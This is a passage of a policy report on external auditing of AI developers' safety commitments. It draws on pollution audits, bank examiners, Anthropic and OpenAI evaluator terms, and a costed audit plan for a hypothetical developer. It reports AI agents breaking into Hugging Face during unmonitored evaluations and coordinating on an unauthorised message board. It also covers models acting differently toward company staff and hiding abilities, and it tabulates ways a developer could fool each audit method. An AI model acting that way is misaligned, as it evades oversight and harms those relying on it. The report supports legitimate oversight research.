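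3. Engineering colleges back-checked a random 20% of the auditors' readings. Their staff arrived unannounced, usually within a couple of weeks of the auditor, and measured the same pollutants in the same places.
4. In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half of auditors got 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter got 35,000.

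Late in the second year, the researchers also back-checked plants under the old rules, without warning the auditors that this might happen. The researchers could then compare auditors' readings with independent ones in both groups.

Under the old rules, auditors reported 93% of plants as meeting the limit for particulates from boiler chimneys and put 73% in a narrow band just below it. The back-checks found only 19% in that band and 59% above the limit. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as meeting the limit.

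The new rules cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Auditors still reported 39% of particulate readings just below the limit, compared with 14% in the back-checks, so some false reporting continued.

These figures allow a rough estimate of how strongly a pass indicated compliance. Under the old rules, about 56% of back-check readings met the limit, but auditors passed nearly 85%. If they passed every reading that truly met the limit, they also passed about 65% of the violations, for a likelihood ratio of about 1.5. On the same assumption, they passed only about 14% of the violations under the new rules, for a ratio of about 7. The auditors used the same technology under both sets of rules.

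About six months after the last audits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new rules than at the others. Water pollution accounted for most of the difference, and the difference in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. The size of the overall difference also depends on a few extremely dirty plants. Capping the highest 1% of readings reduced it to 0.11 standard deviations.

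The dirtiest plants made almost all the cuts in pollution, and the share of readings within the limit barely changed. Duflo and colleagues attribute this to how the regulator used its powers. It issued a closure warning or cut off utilities more than 70% of the time when a plant exceeded a limit more than tenfold, but less than 10% of the time when a plant was less than 50% over. Honest reports seem to have changed plants' behaviour mainly where the regulator was likely to act on them.

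### What the trial can and cannot separate

The trial shows that the whole package worked, but not how much each part contributed, because every plant under the new rules got every part. The researchers had too few plants to test the parts separately, and they suspected that some would do little alone. Without back-checks, for example, an auditor could accept the higher fee and still invent the readings. And if plants could still choose their auditor, a reputation for leniency would still be valuable, even with back-checks.

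The evidence on the bonus for accuracy is weaker. The pollution that auditors reported at plants under the new rules jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations at the start of the second year, when the bonus began. The researchers didn't randomise the bonus, so something else that changed that year could have caused the jump.

The trial rules out one alternative explanation, that the new rules attracted more honest auditors. In the second year, 15 audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once, and they reported more violations at the plants they were assigned to and paid from the fund to audit. Higher income can't explain this either, since a firm that earned more from the fund could spend the extra money on all its audits.

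Duflo and colleagues estimate that the reform cost about $1,300 per plant and produced benefits of $7,300, though they say these figures are far from definitive. They warn that the effects might fade after two years if the back-checkers began colluding with auditors.

Applying the package to AI would be harder in some ways. Gujarat had dozens of audit firms, but few organisations can evaluate the most capable AI models, so random assignment would often mean choosing between two or three. Back-checks would also be less conclusive than measuring a chimney's emissions again, because two competent evaluators may disagree about whether a developer's safety argument is convincing. They would work better on factual claims, such as whether a test ran before the release or how many alerts stayed open.

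### The dam at Brumadinho

On 25 January 2019, a dam holding mining waste collapsed near Brumadinho in Brazil and killed 270 people. The dam belonged to the mining company Vale. Four months earlier, the Brazilian arm of TÜV SÜD, a German certification company, had declared it stable.

TÜV SÜD's engineers had calculated a safety factor of 1.09, so the dam was only about 9% stronger than it needed to be to stay standing. A commonly recommended minimum was 1.3, but the engineers used a lower minimum to justify the certificate. In May 2018 one of them had written in an email that the dam would probably fail the check and Vale would then press them on whether they would sign anyway.

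According to Brazilian prosecutors, Vale had replaced an auditor that refused to certify the dam, and TÜV SÜD could have lost other contracts with Vale. The prosecutors charged 16 people from the two companies in 2020. TÜV SÜD denies legal responsibility for the collapse. In 2023 Vale, without admitting wrongdoing, agreed to pay $55.9 million to settle a US lawsuit over what it had told investors about its dams' safety.

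The certifier's own calculation had already shown that the dam's safety margin was thin. A panel of engineers later found that the dam had shown no obvious signs of distress before it failed, so nobody could easily have predicted the date, but the certifier didn't need to. A better measurement wouldn't have helped much, because the problem was what the certifier's engineers felt able to do with the result they had.

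### Examiners who worked inside banks

Anthropic compares its embedded evaluators to bank examiners, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*. Regulators place examiners inside large banks to spot dangerous risks in time, because a large bank understands its own risks better than any outsider. Anthropic admits the comparison isn't perfect. One difference is that a bank can't choose or dismiss its examiners, whereas the evaluators are at Anthropic by invitation.

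Even examiners with legal powers can become too deferential to the firms they inspect. After the 2008 financial crisis, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, which keeps examiners inside large banks, asked David Beim of Columbia Business School to find out what had gone wrong with its supervision. In his 2009 report, staff described colleagues who deferred to the banks and were afraid to speak up. One said he had seen "capture" set in within his first three weeks on the job. Examiners also relied on the banks for information, which made them reluctant to spoil the relationship.

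A later dispute suggests the problem may have continued. The New York Fed hired Carmen Segarra in 2011 to examine Goldman Sachs and fired her seven months later. She said she was fired because she refused to change her finding that the bank had no adequate company-wide policy on conflicts of interest. The New York Fed denied this. A judge dismissed her lawsuit in 2014 on legal grounds. Segarra had secretly recorded about 46 hours of meetings, and the broadcast extracts included examiners discussing how hard to press Goldman. The extracts are evidence of a cautious culture, but journalists chose them, and they don't establish why she was fired.

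US bank regulators reduce the risk by replacing the lead examiner at each large bank about every five years. Federal law also bars senior examiners from taking a job at a bank they examined until a year after they leave the regulator. Similar rules would make sense for embedded evaluators, who might otherwise hope for a well-paid job with the developer they are assessing.

### The terms at Anthropic and OpenAI

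Reuters reported in October 2026 that Anthropic and OpenAI at first sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish because they feared leaks of trade secrets. Anthropic later became more flexible, according to someone familiar with the talks.

Anthropic is developing three tiers of access, with METR in the highest and SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, in the lowest. In November OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, each of which will study a different subject. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* and thezvi quote OpenAI's descriptions of the work, and UA.News gives more detail on Apollo's access.

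| Arrangement | Scope | What the outsiders can see | Publication and redaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, first tier (SecureBio) | One narrow question, currently a chapter of a risk report | Limited information | Needs Anthropic's approval |
| Anthropic, second tier | Broader than the first tier | More information | Needs no approval; evaluators can publicly challenge redactions |
| Anthropic, third tier (METR) | Risks, incidents and company practices | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk assessors see, except customer data, legal advice and model architecture | Anthropic has no veto; METR can publicly challenge redactions |
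| OpenAI and Apollo | Four agreed claims about whether models work against their developers | Relevant code, data and training results for agreed models and periods | OpenAI can redact confidential evidence; Apollo can explain how this affects its conclusions |
| OpenAI and METR | One very large training run, within which METR sets its own priorities | Saved versions of the model, plus records of training, tests and monitoring | OpenAI removes confidential information first |
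| OpenAI and Transluce | Gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests | Some internal models and training processes | OpenAI removes confidential information first |
| OpenAI and Goodfire | Monitoring and debugging of training runs | The internal workings of models | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, though Goodfire will publish some findings |

The largest difference is in scope. METR can follow a problem through much of Anthropic, but at OpenAI it starts with a single training run. Within that run METR can choose what to search for and which experiments to do, but it could miss a serious failure in another run or in a product. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during evaluations that the company's own monitoring didn't cover. Nobody thought those evaluations needed monitoring, so an outsider who had agreed a scope with OpenAI in June might have left them out too.

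Apollo's four claims are that training didn't reward models for subverting their developers, that strong tests don't provoke subversion, that models haven't attempted it during internal use, and that the reasoning behind it would be detectable. OpenAI can withhold information because of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty, but has agreed not to withhold it merely because it is unfavourable. This promise is useful, but Apollo may find it hard to tell why OpenAI withheld a document without seeing it. Apollo's reports will list the questions it couldn't assess.

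Anthropic's ban on seeing model architecture, the overall design of the network, could also matter, for example if a new design made a model's reasoning harder to monitor. Anthropic worries about leaks because METR also works with other developers. Clubic reports that Anthropic generally tries to share information about architecture after an internal review if the stakes justify it. METR's team at Anthropic is also kept separate from the rest of METR, including colleagues who work with Anthropic on other projects.

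### How much a redaction can hide

The publication terms are better than some earlier ones. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, the participating companies decided which non-public information METR could disclose. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* describes stricter terms for METR and Redwood Research, which found weaknesses in OpenAI's monitoring that summer. OpenAI received a 61-page report, but the evaluators could publish only a broad summary. OpenAI could redact the summary, and the evaluators couldn't independently disclose that it had.

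METR can now say publicly that it disagrees with Anthropic's redactions, without revealing what they cover. Anthropic can redact only material in narrow categories it set in advance. Readers still won't know what is missing, so they may struggle to judge who is right when the two disagree. But Anthropic would have to defend its decision in public, and METR could explain whether the missing material affects its conclusions.

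METR has already tried a more informative approach. When it reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk that Claude Opus 4.6 might commit sabotage, METR (2026) saw the unredacted version and judged the redactions against four criteria, including their scope. A reader who trusts METR therefore learns something about the hidden parts. But if a company withholds a document from the evaluator, nobody outside the company can judge whether it had a good reason.

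A company that redacts nothing could still delay a report until after the model's release. The day before Anthropic announced its terms, METR proposed that developers commit to timely publication. If the date were fixed beforehand, the public could see when a report was late, and the company could not choose the date after seeing the findings.

### Where the terms fall short

In September 2026, more than 100 researchers and organisation leaders signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). It calls for evaluators to be independent of the developer, transparent about their terms and safe from retaliation. It also calls for developers to use several evaluation organisations and to give evaluators access equivalent to that of highly privileged employees.

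Both companies use more than one evaluator, so they at least partly meet that condition. Anthropic's terms for METR nearly meet the forum's demand for access, but Anthropic's restriction on model architecture goes beyond the exceptions the forum allows, which cover only sensitive data belonging to customers and other third parties. SecureBio needs approval to publish, which conflicts with the forum's demand that evaluators keep full editorial control, although Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio broader rights after its current review.

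OpenAI's terms are further from the forum's conditions. The forum wants senior-level access and candid one-to-one conversations with relevant staff, but OpenAI limits Apollo to agreed claims and selected employees. The forum would permit redactions to protect intellectual property, security, privacy and public safety, but only through a time-limited process. OpenAI's right to remove evidence behind a finding could therefore be acceptable or excessive, depending on how broadly OpenAI defines confidential information and how long the redactions take.

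Evaluators have their own interest in these conditions, because wider access and secure funding would make their work easier. Transluce's chief executive signed the letter in a personal capacity, and two months later his organisation accepted narrower terms from OpenAI. Evaluators have little bargaining power, because one that refuses the terms offered may get no access. Apollo described its pilot as an ambitious first step towards broader rights.

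Critics also compare the agreements with what OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised. On 12 September he pledged to match Anthropic's plan for evaluators inside the company, and said they would have "employee-like access". Boise State Public Radio reports that Tomek Korbak, one of the safety researchers OpenAI fired in October, called this "an awkward overpromise" that the company now wants to quietly walk back. Thezvi is pleased that OpenAI chose credible partners, but thinks the terms break the pledge. He notes that OpenAI's announcement cited its commitments under the White House accord and didn't mention Altman's promise.

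OpenAI has replied that it is giving outsiders deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models, and that it expects to expand this first phase. But an employee who could discuss their work only with approved colleagues, and couldn't read the company's internal chat, would have unusually limited access. The November terms fall short of what Altman's words ordinarily mean, although later phases could still match them.

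### Money, access and business ties

METR says in *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* that it takes no compensation for its risk assessments, though companies have given it access and free use of their models. That removes the most obvious conflict of interest, but an evaluator that needs access to a company's next model still has a reason not to offend the company. METR has tested some Chinese models without their developers' involvement, which is possible when anyone can download the weights, but it can't investigate a developer's internal monitoring that way.

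A reviewer's record offers some evidence of its independence. In May 2026, METR published a review concluding that a section of an Anthropic risk report didn't adequately support its conclusion (METR 2026). Five months later, Anthropic gave METR its widest access. The criticism evidently didn't end METR's role as a reviewer, though this is only one case and Anthropic may have had other reasons for granting the access.

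Commercial evaluators have more complicated ties to developers. Anthropic is working with Faculty, the AI business of the consulting firm Accenture, to evaluate models and test whether they behave as intended. In December 2025, Accenture and Anthropic announced a joint business group to help companies adopt Claude, and planned to train about 30,000 Accenture staff to use it. Accenture therefore has a commercial interest in clients trusting the product its subsidiary would evaluate.

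Anthropic says its evaluators should have no stake in the company and should not depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture is so large that it may not need Anthropic's business to survive, but the AI Evaluator Forum's stricter condition rules out evaluators with other significant commercial business with the developer. Faculty might still do good technical work, and its staff may know nothing of the sales targets, but readers would have more reason to trust its favourable findings if another evaluator repeated some of the tests.

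Accounting has dealt with this conflict. In 2000 the accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned about $25 million for auditing the energy company Enron and about $27 million for other services. Enron collapsed in 2001 after a large accounting fraud. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 barred auditors from selling many kinds of consulting to the listed companies they audit, but companies still hire and pay their own auditors.

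According to a report in The Information that thezvi cites, OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and Goodfire turned it down. The refusal suggests that Goodfire values its independence, but an evaluator that might sell itself to the company it assesses has an unusually large financial incentive to stay on good terms with it. Since Goodfire's main audience is OpenAI's researchers, its work may be better understood as technical help than as an inspection.

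A central fund like Gujarat's could weaken these ties. AI developers would pay a levy, and a public body would choose and pay the evaluators. But only a handful of developers would finance the fund, and any of them might threaten to leave or lobby to shrink it. Washington Mutual, the largest US bank ever to fail, provided roughly 12% to 15% of the revenue of its federal regulator, the Office of Thrift Supervision. The regulator found hundreds of serious problems at the bank but was slow to take formal action. There is no proof that the fees caused the delay, but banks also had leverage because they could switch to another regulator. A levy would avoid that weakness if developers could not escape it by choosing a different evaluator.

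### What the law adds

OpenAI, quoted by ITPro, says it agreed to independent assessments of its safety controls under the voluntary White House accord. OpenAI chose the assessors and negotiated their access, so their contracts determine whether they can examine more than documents. Reuters reports that METR will describe the scope, access and limitations of its work at Anthropic, but this disclosure also depends on an agreement between the two organisations.

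California's SB 53 requires large developers to report to what extent outside evaluators helped assess a model's catastrophic risks, but it doesn't require them to hire any. An earlier bill, SB 1047, would have required developers of the largest models to hire an independent auditor every year from 2026, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. The developer would have chosen and paid the auditor, as the plants did under Gujarat's old rules.

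SB 813, introduced in California in 2025, proposed letting the attorney general approve private bodies to certify AI developers. Certified developers would have gained some protection against personal-injury lawsuits. State approval, like the Gujarat regulator's certification of its auditors, could exclude incompetent certifiers, but it wouldn't stop developers from looking for the most lenient approved one, and the legal protection would have given them a reason to do so.

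Illinois will require audits of large AI developers from 2028. Developers will not be able to opt out, but the audits will be little more than document reviews unless auditors can draw their own samples and question staff.

The European Union's AI Act gives an inspector the strongest power to go beyond documents. The European Commission can evaluate a general-purpose model itself if the provider's documents aren't enough to judge compliance, or if it wants to investigate a systemic risk. It can demand access through the model's programming interface or by other technical means, including access to source code, and can appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation. A provider that refuses access risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission has had these powers since August 2026.

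Here the regulator picks the evaluator, and the developer can't dismiss an expert whose findings it dislikes. Companies that sign the EU's Code of Practice also promise to use independent external evaluators in many cases, but they pick the evaluators themselves.

The Commission's power to evaluate covers models more clearly than it covers the developer's daily conduct. Its experts could re-run Larkfield's dangerous-capability tests and look for abilities that Larkfield missed. But the Commission would mostly have to ask Larkfield for records to find out whether engineers read their alerts or whether safety researchers got their computing power. It could fine Larkfield for supplying false records, but only if someone discovered that they were false.

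## Matching methods to AI safety commitments, and what each costs

Suppose Larkfield lets an independent assessor use all five methods and publish her findings. She still has to choose among them, because her time is limited and a method that works well on one commitment may produce almost no evidence about another.

Each cell below lists, in order, whether the method could expose paper compliance, the access she needs, and Larkfield's easiest way to defeat her. "Yes" means the method could expose paper compliance on its own.

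| Commitment | Unannounced visit | Re-performance | Record cross-check | Staff interviews | Outcome indicators |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Test each model | Rarely; test servers; stage a run | Yes; the model, prompts and scoring rules; supply a different version | Yes; scheduler, request logs, fingerprints; run long but easy tests | Partly; the testers, in private; choose who talks | Rarely; reports of misuse; don't look for misuse |
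| 2. Monitor agents | Yes; live alert queue and job list; clear the queue while she signs in | Yes; raw alerts and permission to plant cases; warn the engineers | Yes; scheduler and the monitor's inventory; run agents outside the scheduler | Partly; engineers from every shift; coach them | Partly; incident log and raw sessions; call incidents expected behaviour |
| 3. Restrict access to weights | Yes; live permissions, offices, data centre; cut the access list when she arrives | Yes; permission to try to reach the weights; exclude unofficial copies | Partly; access logs and payroll; share one account | Partly; engineers and contractors; offer only security managers | Rarely; reports of theft; fail to notice a theft |
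| 4. Give 10% of computing power to safety research | No; live scheduler; relabel a day's jobs | Partly; code and notes behind sampled jobs; write vague notes | Yes; invoices, scheduler, project codes; define safety broadly | Partly; current and former safety researchers; make them afraid of exposure | No; published research; publish a few cheap papers |
| 5. Halt at a threshold | No; current training runs; wait until she leaves | Partly; a drill with an invented test score; halt only in drills | Partly; history of the threshold, launch plans, contracts; raise the threshold before testing | Yes; staff of every rank, including sales; coach the executives | No; past crossings, if any; never record one |

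These ratings are judgements based on how the methods have worked in other industries. Nobody appears to have compared all five at an AI developer.

### The cells that decide the choice

The choice of method is easiest for commitment 4, because a yearly share of computing power can be calculated only from invoices, scheduler logs and project codes. On the day of a surprise visit, safety research might be using 30% of the chips or none, and either would be consistent with a yearly average of 10%. Interviews help mainly by showing the assessor where to look. If a safety researcher says that managers refused all her requests for computing power in March, the assessor can start with the March logs.

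Commitment 5 has no such records, because Larkfield has never had to halt. The assessor can run a drill in which the on-call staff receive an invented score above the threshold, and see whether they know how to stop a training run. But a drill takes only a few hours, whereas Larkfield might lose a product in a real halt. Interviews are the only method that addresses whether executives would accept that loss, and even good interviews leave a lot of doubt.

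For commitment 2, the assessor has several good methods and should combine those that Larkfield can't defeat in the same way. Suppose each of two methods catches 70% of paper compliers. Together they catch 91% if their failures are unrelated, but the second adds nothing if the same tip-off defeats both. A tip-off can defeat both planted cases and unannounced visits, so she might instead pair planted cases with a comparison of the scheduler with the monitor's inventory, since warning the engineers wouldn't by itself connect an unmonitored agent to the monitor.

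She can also use one form of re-performance to check another. If engineers handle 95% of her planted cases correctly but only 80% of the ordinary alerts she re-reviews, somebody may have warned them about the planted ones. The planted cases may also have been easier, so she should check that first.

Re-performance and record checks work well together on commitment 1 because each makes the other harder to defeat. A fingerprint of the weights shows whether Larkfield gave her the version it released, and her own tests show whether Larkfield's long tests were too easy. She also needs the log of requests to see when employees began using the model. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of the final version come too late for some of the worst risks, which can arise while a developer uses the model internally.

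The assessor should run some of her tests from an ordinary customer's account. Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* describes research by Transluce in which models changed their behaviour depending on who they seemed to be talking to. The effects were small on average, but models tended to answer AI company staff more cautiously. If she worked only from a Larkfield staff account, she might therefore see slightly better behaviour than the public does.

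For commitment 3, trying to reach the weights is probably the most productive test per day of work. It is also the most dangerous, because a successful attempt gives an outsider the weights, and a written account of it would help a thief. Larkfield could instead ask her to retrieve a harmless file stored behind the same protections. These would have to be identical, or she would only be testing protections that Larkfield had set up for her visit.

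Outcome indicators take little of the assessor's time, and they can show that a procedure doesn't work even when everyone follows it. She should therefore read the incident reports, even though the column for outcome indicators looks weak and she can't rely on the reports.

### Proposals for arranging the work

Three proposals describe how much an outsider should be able to do. They measure different things, so a high level in one doesn't guarantee much in another.

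*Third-Party Compliance Reviews for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Homewood and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to this problem because it discusses how to check whether a developer follows its own framework. It covers six questions: who conducts the review, what information the reviewers use, how they assess compliance, what they disclose, how the findings affect development and deployment, and when the review takes place. For each question, it suggests a minimalist, a more ambitious and a comprehensive approach.

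A developer could therefore hire an excellent reviewer, which is ambitious, and show her only documents, which isn't. The answer on information largely determines which methods she can use:

- If a minimalist review gives her only documents, she can compare them with each other, but she is relying on records Larkfield selected.
- If a more ambitious review adds private conversations with staff, she can interview people and ask for the records that they mention.
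- If a comprehensive review adds live systems and the models themselves, she can re-perform controls and search for incidents that Larkfield missed.

Unannounced visits also depend on the answer about timing. A review every January can be thorough, but it can't be a surprise.

Brundage and colleagues define four assurance levels, ranked by how much confidence an audit justifies. They recommend the first level as a baseline for frontier AI developers and the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced. At the first level, auditors can mainly draw conclusions about a particular system, so they could re-run model tests and read the records the company supplies. At the second, they see more non-public information, rely less on the company's statements and pay more attention to the company as a whole, which should allow proper record checks and staff interviews.

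Unannounced visits and planted cases would fit best at the third and fourth levels, where auditors take less for granted. Brundage and colleagues don't think these levels are feasible yet. But an assessor needs no new technology to inspect an alert queue without warning, so Larkfield could allow that now, even if it can't yet prove that it has no hidden data centre.

They also want an audit finding to expire when its assumptions no longer hold. Larkfield releases a model every three months, so a finding about its capability tests might last only until the next release. A finding about who can stop an agent could last longer, unless Larkfield reorganised the team.

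The third proposal covers access to models. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, define three levels:

| Level | Access to the model | Information about it |
|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Send requests and read the outputs | Minimal |
| AL2 | Also see some internals, such as the probabilities it gives to possible next words | Substantial |
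| AL3 | See all its internals and train it further | Comprehensive |

Evaluators can re-perform capability tests at all three levels, and the tests become more convincing as access increases. At AL3, for example, an evaluator can train a copy of the model to find out whether it was hiding an ability. At AL2 and AL3, evaluators can also receive the developer's own test results and details of its safeguards, which allows some cross-checking. Charnock and colleagues think the levels correspond to three standards of access in the EU's Code of Practice, with AL1 as "best practice", AL2 as "the state of the art" and AL3 as something more innovative.

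But none of the three levels is designed to show who reads Larkfield's alerts, who can copy its weights or how it divides its chips. An evaluator with AL3 access to every model could still be unable to check most of the five commitments.

### What outsiders have spent so far

Outside evaluators have now done enough work inside developers to give a rough idea of the staffing it requires. The last column assumes full-time work and 20 working days a month.

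| Work | People | Duration | Inspector-days |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR inside Anthropic, announced in October 2026 | 6 | Continuing | 120 a month |
| Apollo Research inside OpenAI | 6 | 4 months | 480 |
| METR and Redwood Research, tests of OpenAI's monitoring | 2 | 3 weeks | 30 |
| METR, tests of Anthropic's monitoring | 1 | 3 weeks | 15 |
| Investigation after the Hugging Face breach | 3 | 6 days on site | 18 |

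Reuters reports the size of METR's team at Anthropic, and thezvi describes Apollo's team and schedule. Greenblatt and his two co-investigators worked more than their 18 days on site, since they also had to write a long report. Mother Jones reports that OpenAI first gave them two days, then invited them back twice.

The two short monitoring tests found a lot for the time they took. According to METR, each found several new vulnerabilities, even though the one at Anthropic covered only some of its monitoring and security systems. Later tests may find less per day if developers fix the easy problems. Three weeks would also be too short to show that a system is sound, because it takes much less work to find a vulnerability than to show that there are none.

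Evaluators also need money for work that nobody pays them to do. METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) estimated that METR could make good use of about $5 million in 2026 for each of its three main areas: capabilities, risk assessment and monitoring. By August 2026, METR had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months. Donors may pay this over several years, and it also covers other research, so it isn't METR's annual budget.

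For comparison, the US Government Accountability Office found in 2025 that companies' audit fees rose by a median of about $219,000, or 13%, in the year they lost their exemption from having an auditor test their financial controls under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. That figure excludes spending on their own staff, and most of these companies were much smaller than a leading AI developer.

### Costs to the developer

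Larkfield's own staff have to set up accounts, explain systems, find records and check reports for errors. No developer seems to have published how many hours this takes, but the time depends on the type of evidence. For its first review of an Anthropic sabotage report, METR (2025) used existing internal documents, written answers to its questions, and interviews with key employees. Existing documents take almost no time to provide. Written answers may take several people a day or two, including edits by a manager and a lawyer, and the editing makes them worse evidence than a conversation. Charnock and colleagues suggest appointing one person to coordinate the evaluation, which would keep assessors from asking several teams for the same log.

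Delay matters most for commitment 1. Charnock and colleagues found that the time evaluators get before a release has ranged from none to more than 20 business days. Apollo and the UK's AI Security Institute had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. If Larkfield waited 20 business days for each of its four yearly releases, the delays would total 16 weeks a year. An assessor who already works inside the company can write her tests while the model is still training. Running them on the final version might then take only a few days. Checks on the other four commitments needn't delay a release. METR designed its Frontier Risk Report to assess companies periodically rather than at each release, which also avoids delay, though a model could come out between reports.

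The cost of leaked secrets is the hardest to estimate. Charnock and colleagues warn that even an evaluator who can see only a model's word probabilities may be able to work out parts of its design. People who evaluate several developers can also unintentionally carry know-how from one to another. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives information about computing power and training as examples of what the company considers too commercially sensitive to publish, so even the accounts behind commitment 4 need protection.

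Evaluators are also targets. METR disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen one of its keys for using public models and later probed its public systems. METR believes they got no sensitive information, but a thief who couldn't get into Larkfield might try the assessor's laptop instead.

Most of the remedies are ordinary security measures. Larkfield can give assessors temporary accounts, keep the most sensitive documents in a reading room and record which files they open. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week project in which Transluce staff will work at OpenAI's offices on OpenAI's devices. OpenAI will pay for the computing power, but Transluce won't accept a fee. Working on the developer's premises and devices reduces leakage, but it lets the developer see what the assessors look at. Larkfield could have its security team keep the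 record of opened files and bar the managers under review from reading it.

### A budget of 24 inspector-months

Apollo's team at OpenAI amounts to 24 inspector-months. The budget below spends the same amount on Larkfield over one year. The hours are guesses, chosen to make the trade-offs visible:

- A month has 20 working days of 7.5 hours, so the assessors have 480 days.
- They spend 60 days learning Larkfield's systems and 60 writing and correcting the report. They keep another 40 in reserve for unexpected leads.
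- For each of four releases, they spend 15 days on re-running tests and writing new ones, and five on dates and versions.
- Re-reviewing an alert takes half an hour, so 299 alerts take about 20 days. Planting a case takes a day and a half, so 20 cases take 30 days.
- Two assessors spend two days on each of four unannounced visits, divided equally between commitments 2 and 3.
- Two assessors spend three weeks trying to reach the weights.
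- Checking what a supposed safety-research job really did takes an hour, so 120 jobs take 16 days.
- An interview takes half a day, including the search for a record that supports it. The assessors interview 122 people and spend five more days on an anonymous survey about halting.
- They run two halt drills, at five days each.
- They spend another 42 days on record checks for commitments 2 to 5, and ten on searching agents' sessions for missed incidents.

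| Days spent on | Visits | Re-performance | Records | Interviews | Outcomes | Total | Total if interviews are banned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Testing models | 0 | 60 | 20 | 10 | 0 | 90 | 90 |
| 2. Monitoring agents | 8 | 50 | 12 | 10 | 10 | 90 | 90 |
| 3. Restricting weights | 8 | 30 | 6 | 6 | 0 | 50 | 44 |
| 4. Computing power | 0 | 16 | 14 | 10 | 0 | 40 | 36 |
| 5. Halting | 0 | 10 | 10 | 30 | 0 | 50 | 40 |
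| Learning, writing and reserve | | | | | | 160 | 180 |
| Total | 16 | 166 | 62 | 66 | 10 | 480 | 480 |

Re-performance takes up about half of the 320 days needed to check the commitments, mostly because capability tests are slow. The computing power commitment takes the fewest days to check. If a quarter of the 120 sampled jobs turned out to be ordinary product work, the margin of error would be about eight percentage points either way, small enough to show that the label "safety research" is unreliable.

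If each assessor costs $400,000 a year, including salary, equipment and overheads, the budget is $800,000. That is less than 0.16% of Larkfield's revenue, which is above SB 53's $500 million threshold. The interviews would take perhaps an hour of each person's time, or about 16 working days in total. A coordinator working half-time on the assessment would spend far longer on it, 120 days of a 240-day working year.

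Six assessors who stayed for four months would see only one or two of the four releases, and Larkfield would know that nobody would visit in the other eight. Two assessors could stay all year, but they probably wouldn't know enough about biology, hacking, computer security and accounting. A better compromise might be one assessor who stays all year, with specialists sharing the remaining 12 person-months.

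### If nobody may be interviewed

A ban on interviews, including the survey, would free 66 days. The assessors would need some of those days to understand the company, because an engineer can explain in ten minutes what an outsider might take a day to work out from the code. In the last column of the budget, 20 of the 66 days go to learning the systems.

The assessors spend the other 46 days on substitutes. Ten go to the history of test runs, ten to the engineers' shift notes, and six to rejected requests for chips. They spend the last 20 on commitment 5, running two more halt drills and reading launch plans and old versions of the threshold.

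The substitutes work fairly well for commitments 1 and 4, where people leave records of what they wanted and didn't get. They work badly for commitment 5, because four successful drills show that the on-call staff know how to stop a run, but not whether the chief executive would let them. The assessors might do better to spend those 20 days on another commitment and report that they couldn't judge whether Larkfield would halt.

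A ban would also deprive them of leads that don't appear in any budget. Sydney Von Arx of Nightingale told NPR that employees help outside researchers find their blind spots. At OpenAI, an internal team had noticed agents on an unauthorised message board weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. An assessor talking informally with that team might have heard about the board, while one with only the alert log would have had to guess that it existed.

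Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that an auditor with a million documents can get no more done than one with none, and that auditors mainly need access to people. His claim seems too strong for commitment 4, where a few well-chosen records settle most of the question, but it is close to the truth for commitment 5.

### Whether six people are enough

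Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs told Global Security Mag that METR's team is too small: "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab." He expects the team to spend most of its time keeping up with internal documents and to leave something important unread. He thinks Anthropic should add evaluators as its models become more capable.

Large banks do have many more examiners. In 2012 the New York Times reported that about 40 examiners from the Federal Reserve Bank of New York and 70 staff from another federal regulator worked inside JPMorgan Chase. The bank had about 260,000 employees, or about 2,400 for each examiner. Six assessors at a developer with 3,000 employees would be one for every 500. But this comparison makes oversight of the developer look stronger than it would be, because the developer's thousands of AI agents also need watching and bank examiners have decades of established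 procedure to follow.

Regulators had a team of 110 assigned to JPMorgan but placed none of them in the bank's chief investment office, which lost more than $6 billion on trades in 2012. The team missed the problem partly for that reason.

Random selection is one answer to Krell's objection. Checking 59 random alerts would probably expose a 5% failure rate at a developer of any size, so six people can catch widespread neglect.

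Random checks are much less likely to catch a single disaster. Suppose Larkfield runs 2,000 evaluations in a quarter and agents escape from one of them. A random sample of 59 has only about a 3% chance of including it. Assessors should examine the riskiest evaluations and randomly sample the rest, but they may misjudge which ones are risky. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, also doubts the value of having people read random AI interactions, because he thinks it won't help them anticipate new kinds of problems.

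Random selection doesn't make up for missing expertise. Chiodo argues that an audit team needs someone to match every role on the development team, which six people can't do. But an assessor may be able to check whether an engineer reads alerts without being able to do the engineer's whole job. Expertise matters more when the assessor has to judge whether the tests are any good.

### How reliable AI assistants are

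The other way to stretch a small team is to have AI models do most of the reading. Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) quotes the investigators of the Hugging Face breach, who had to do this because a manual analysis would have been "completely infeasible" in the time they had. They estimated that the model use cost roughly $400,000 at list prices, which OpenAI covered. Analyzing records from about a week therefore cost half as much as the two inspector-years above.

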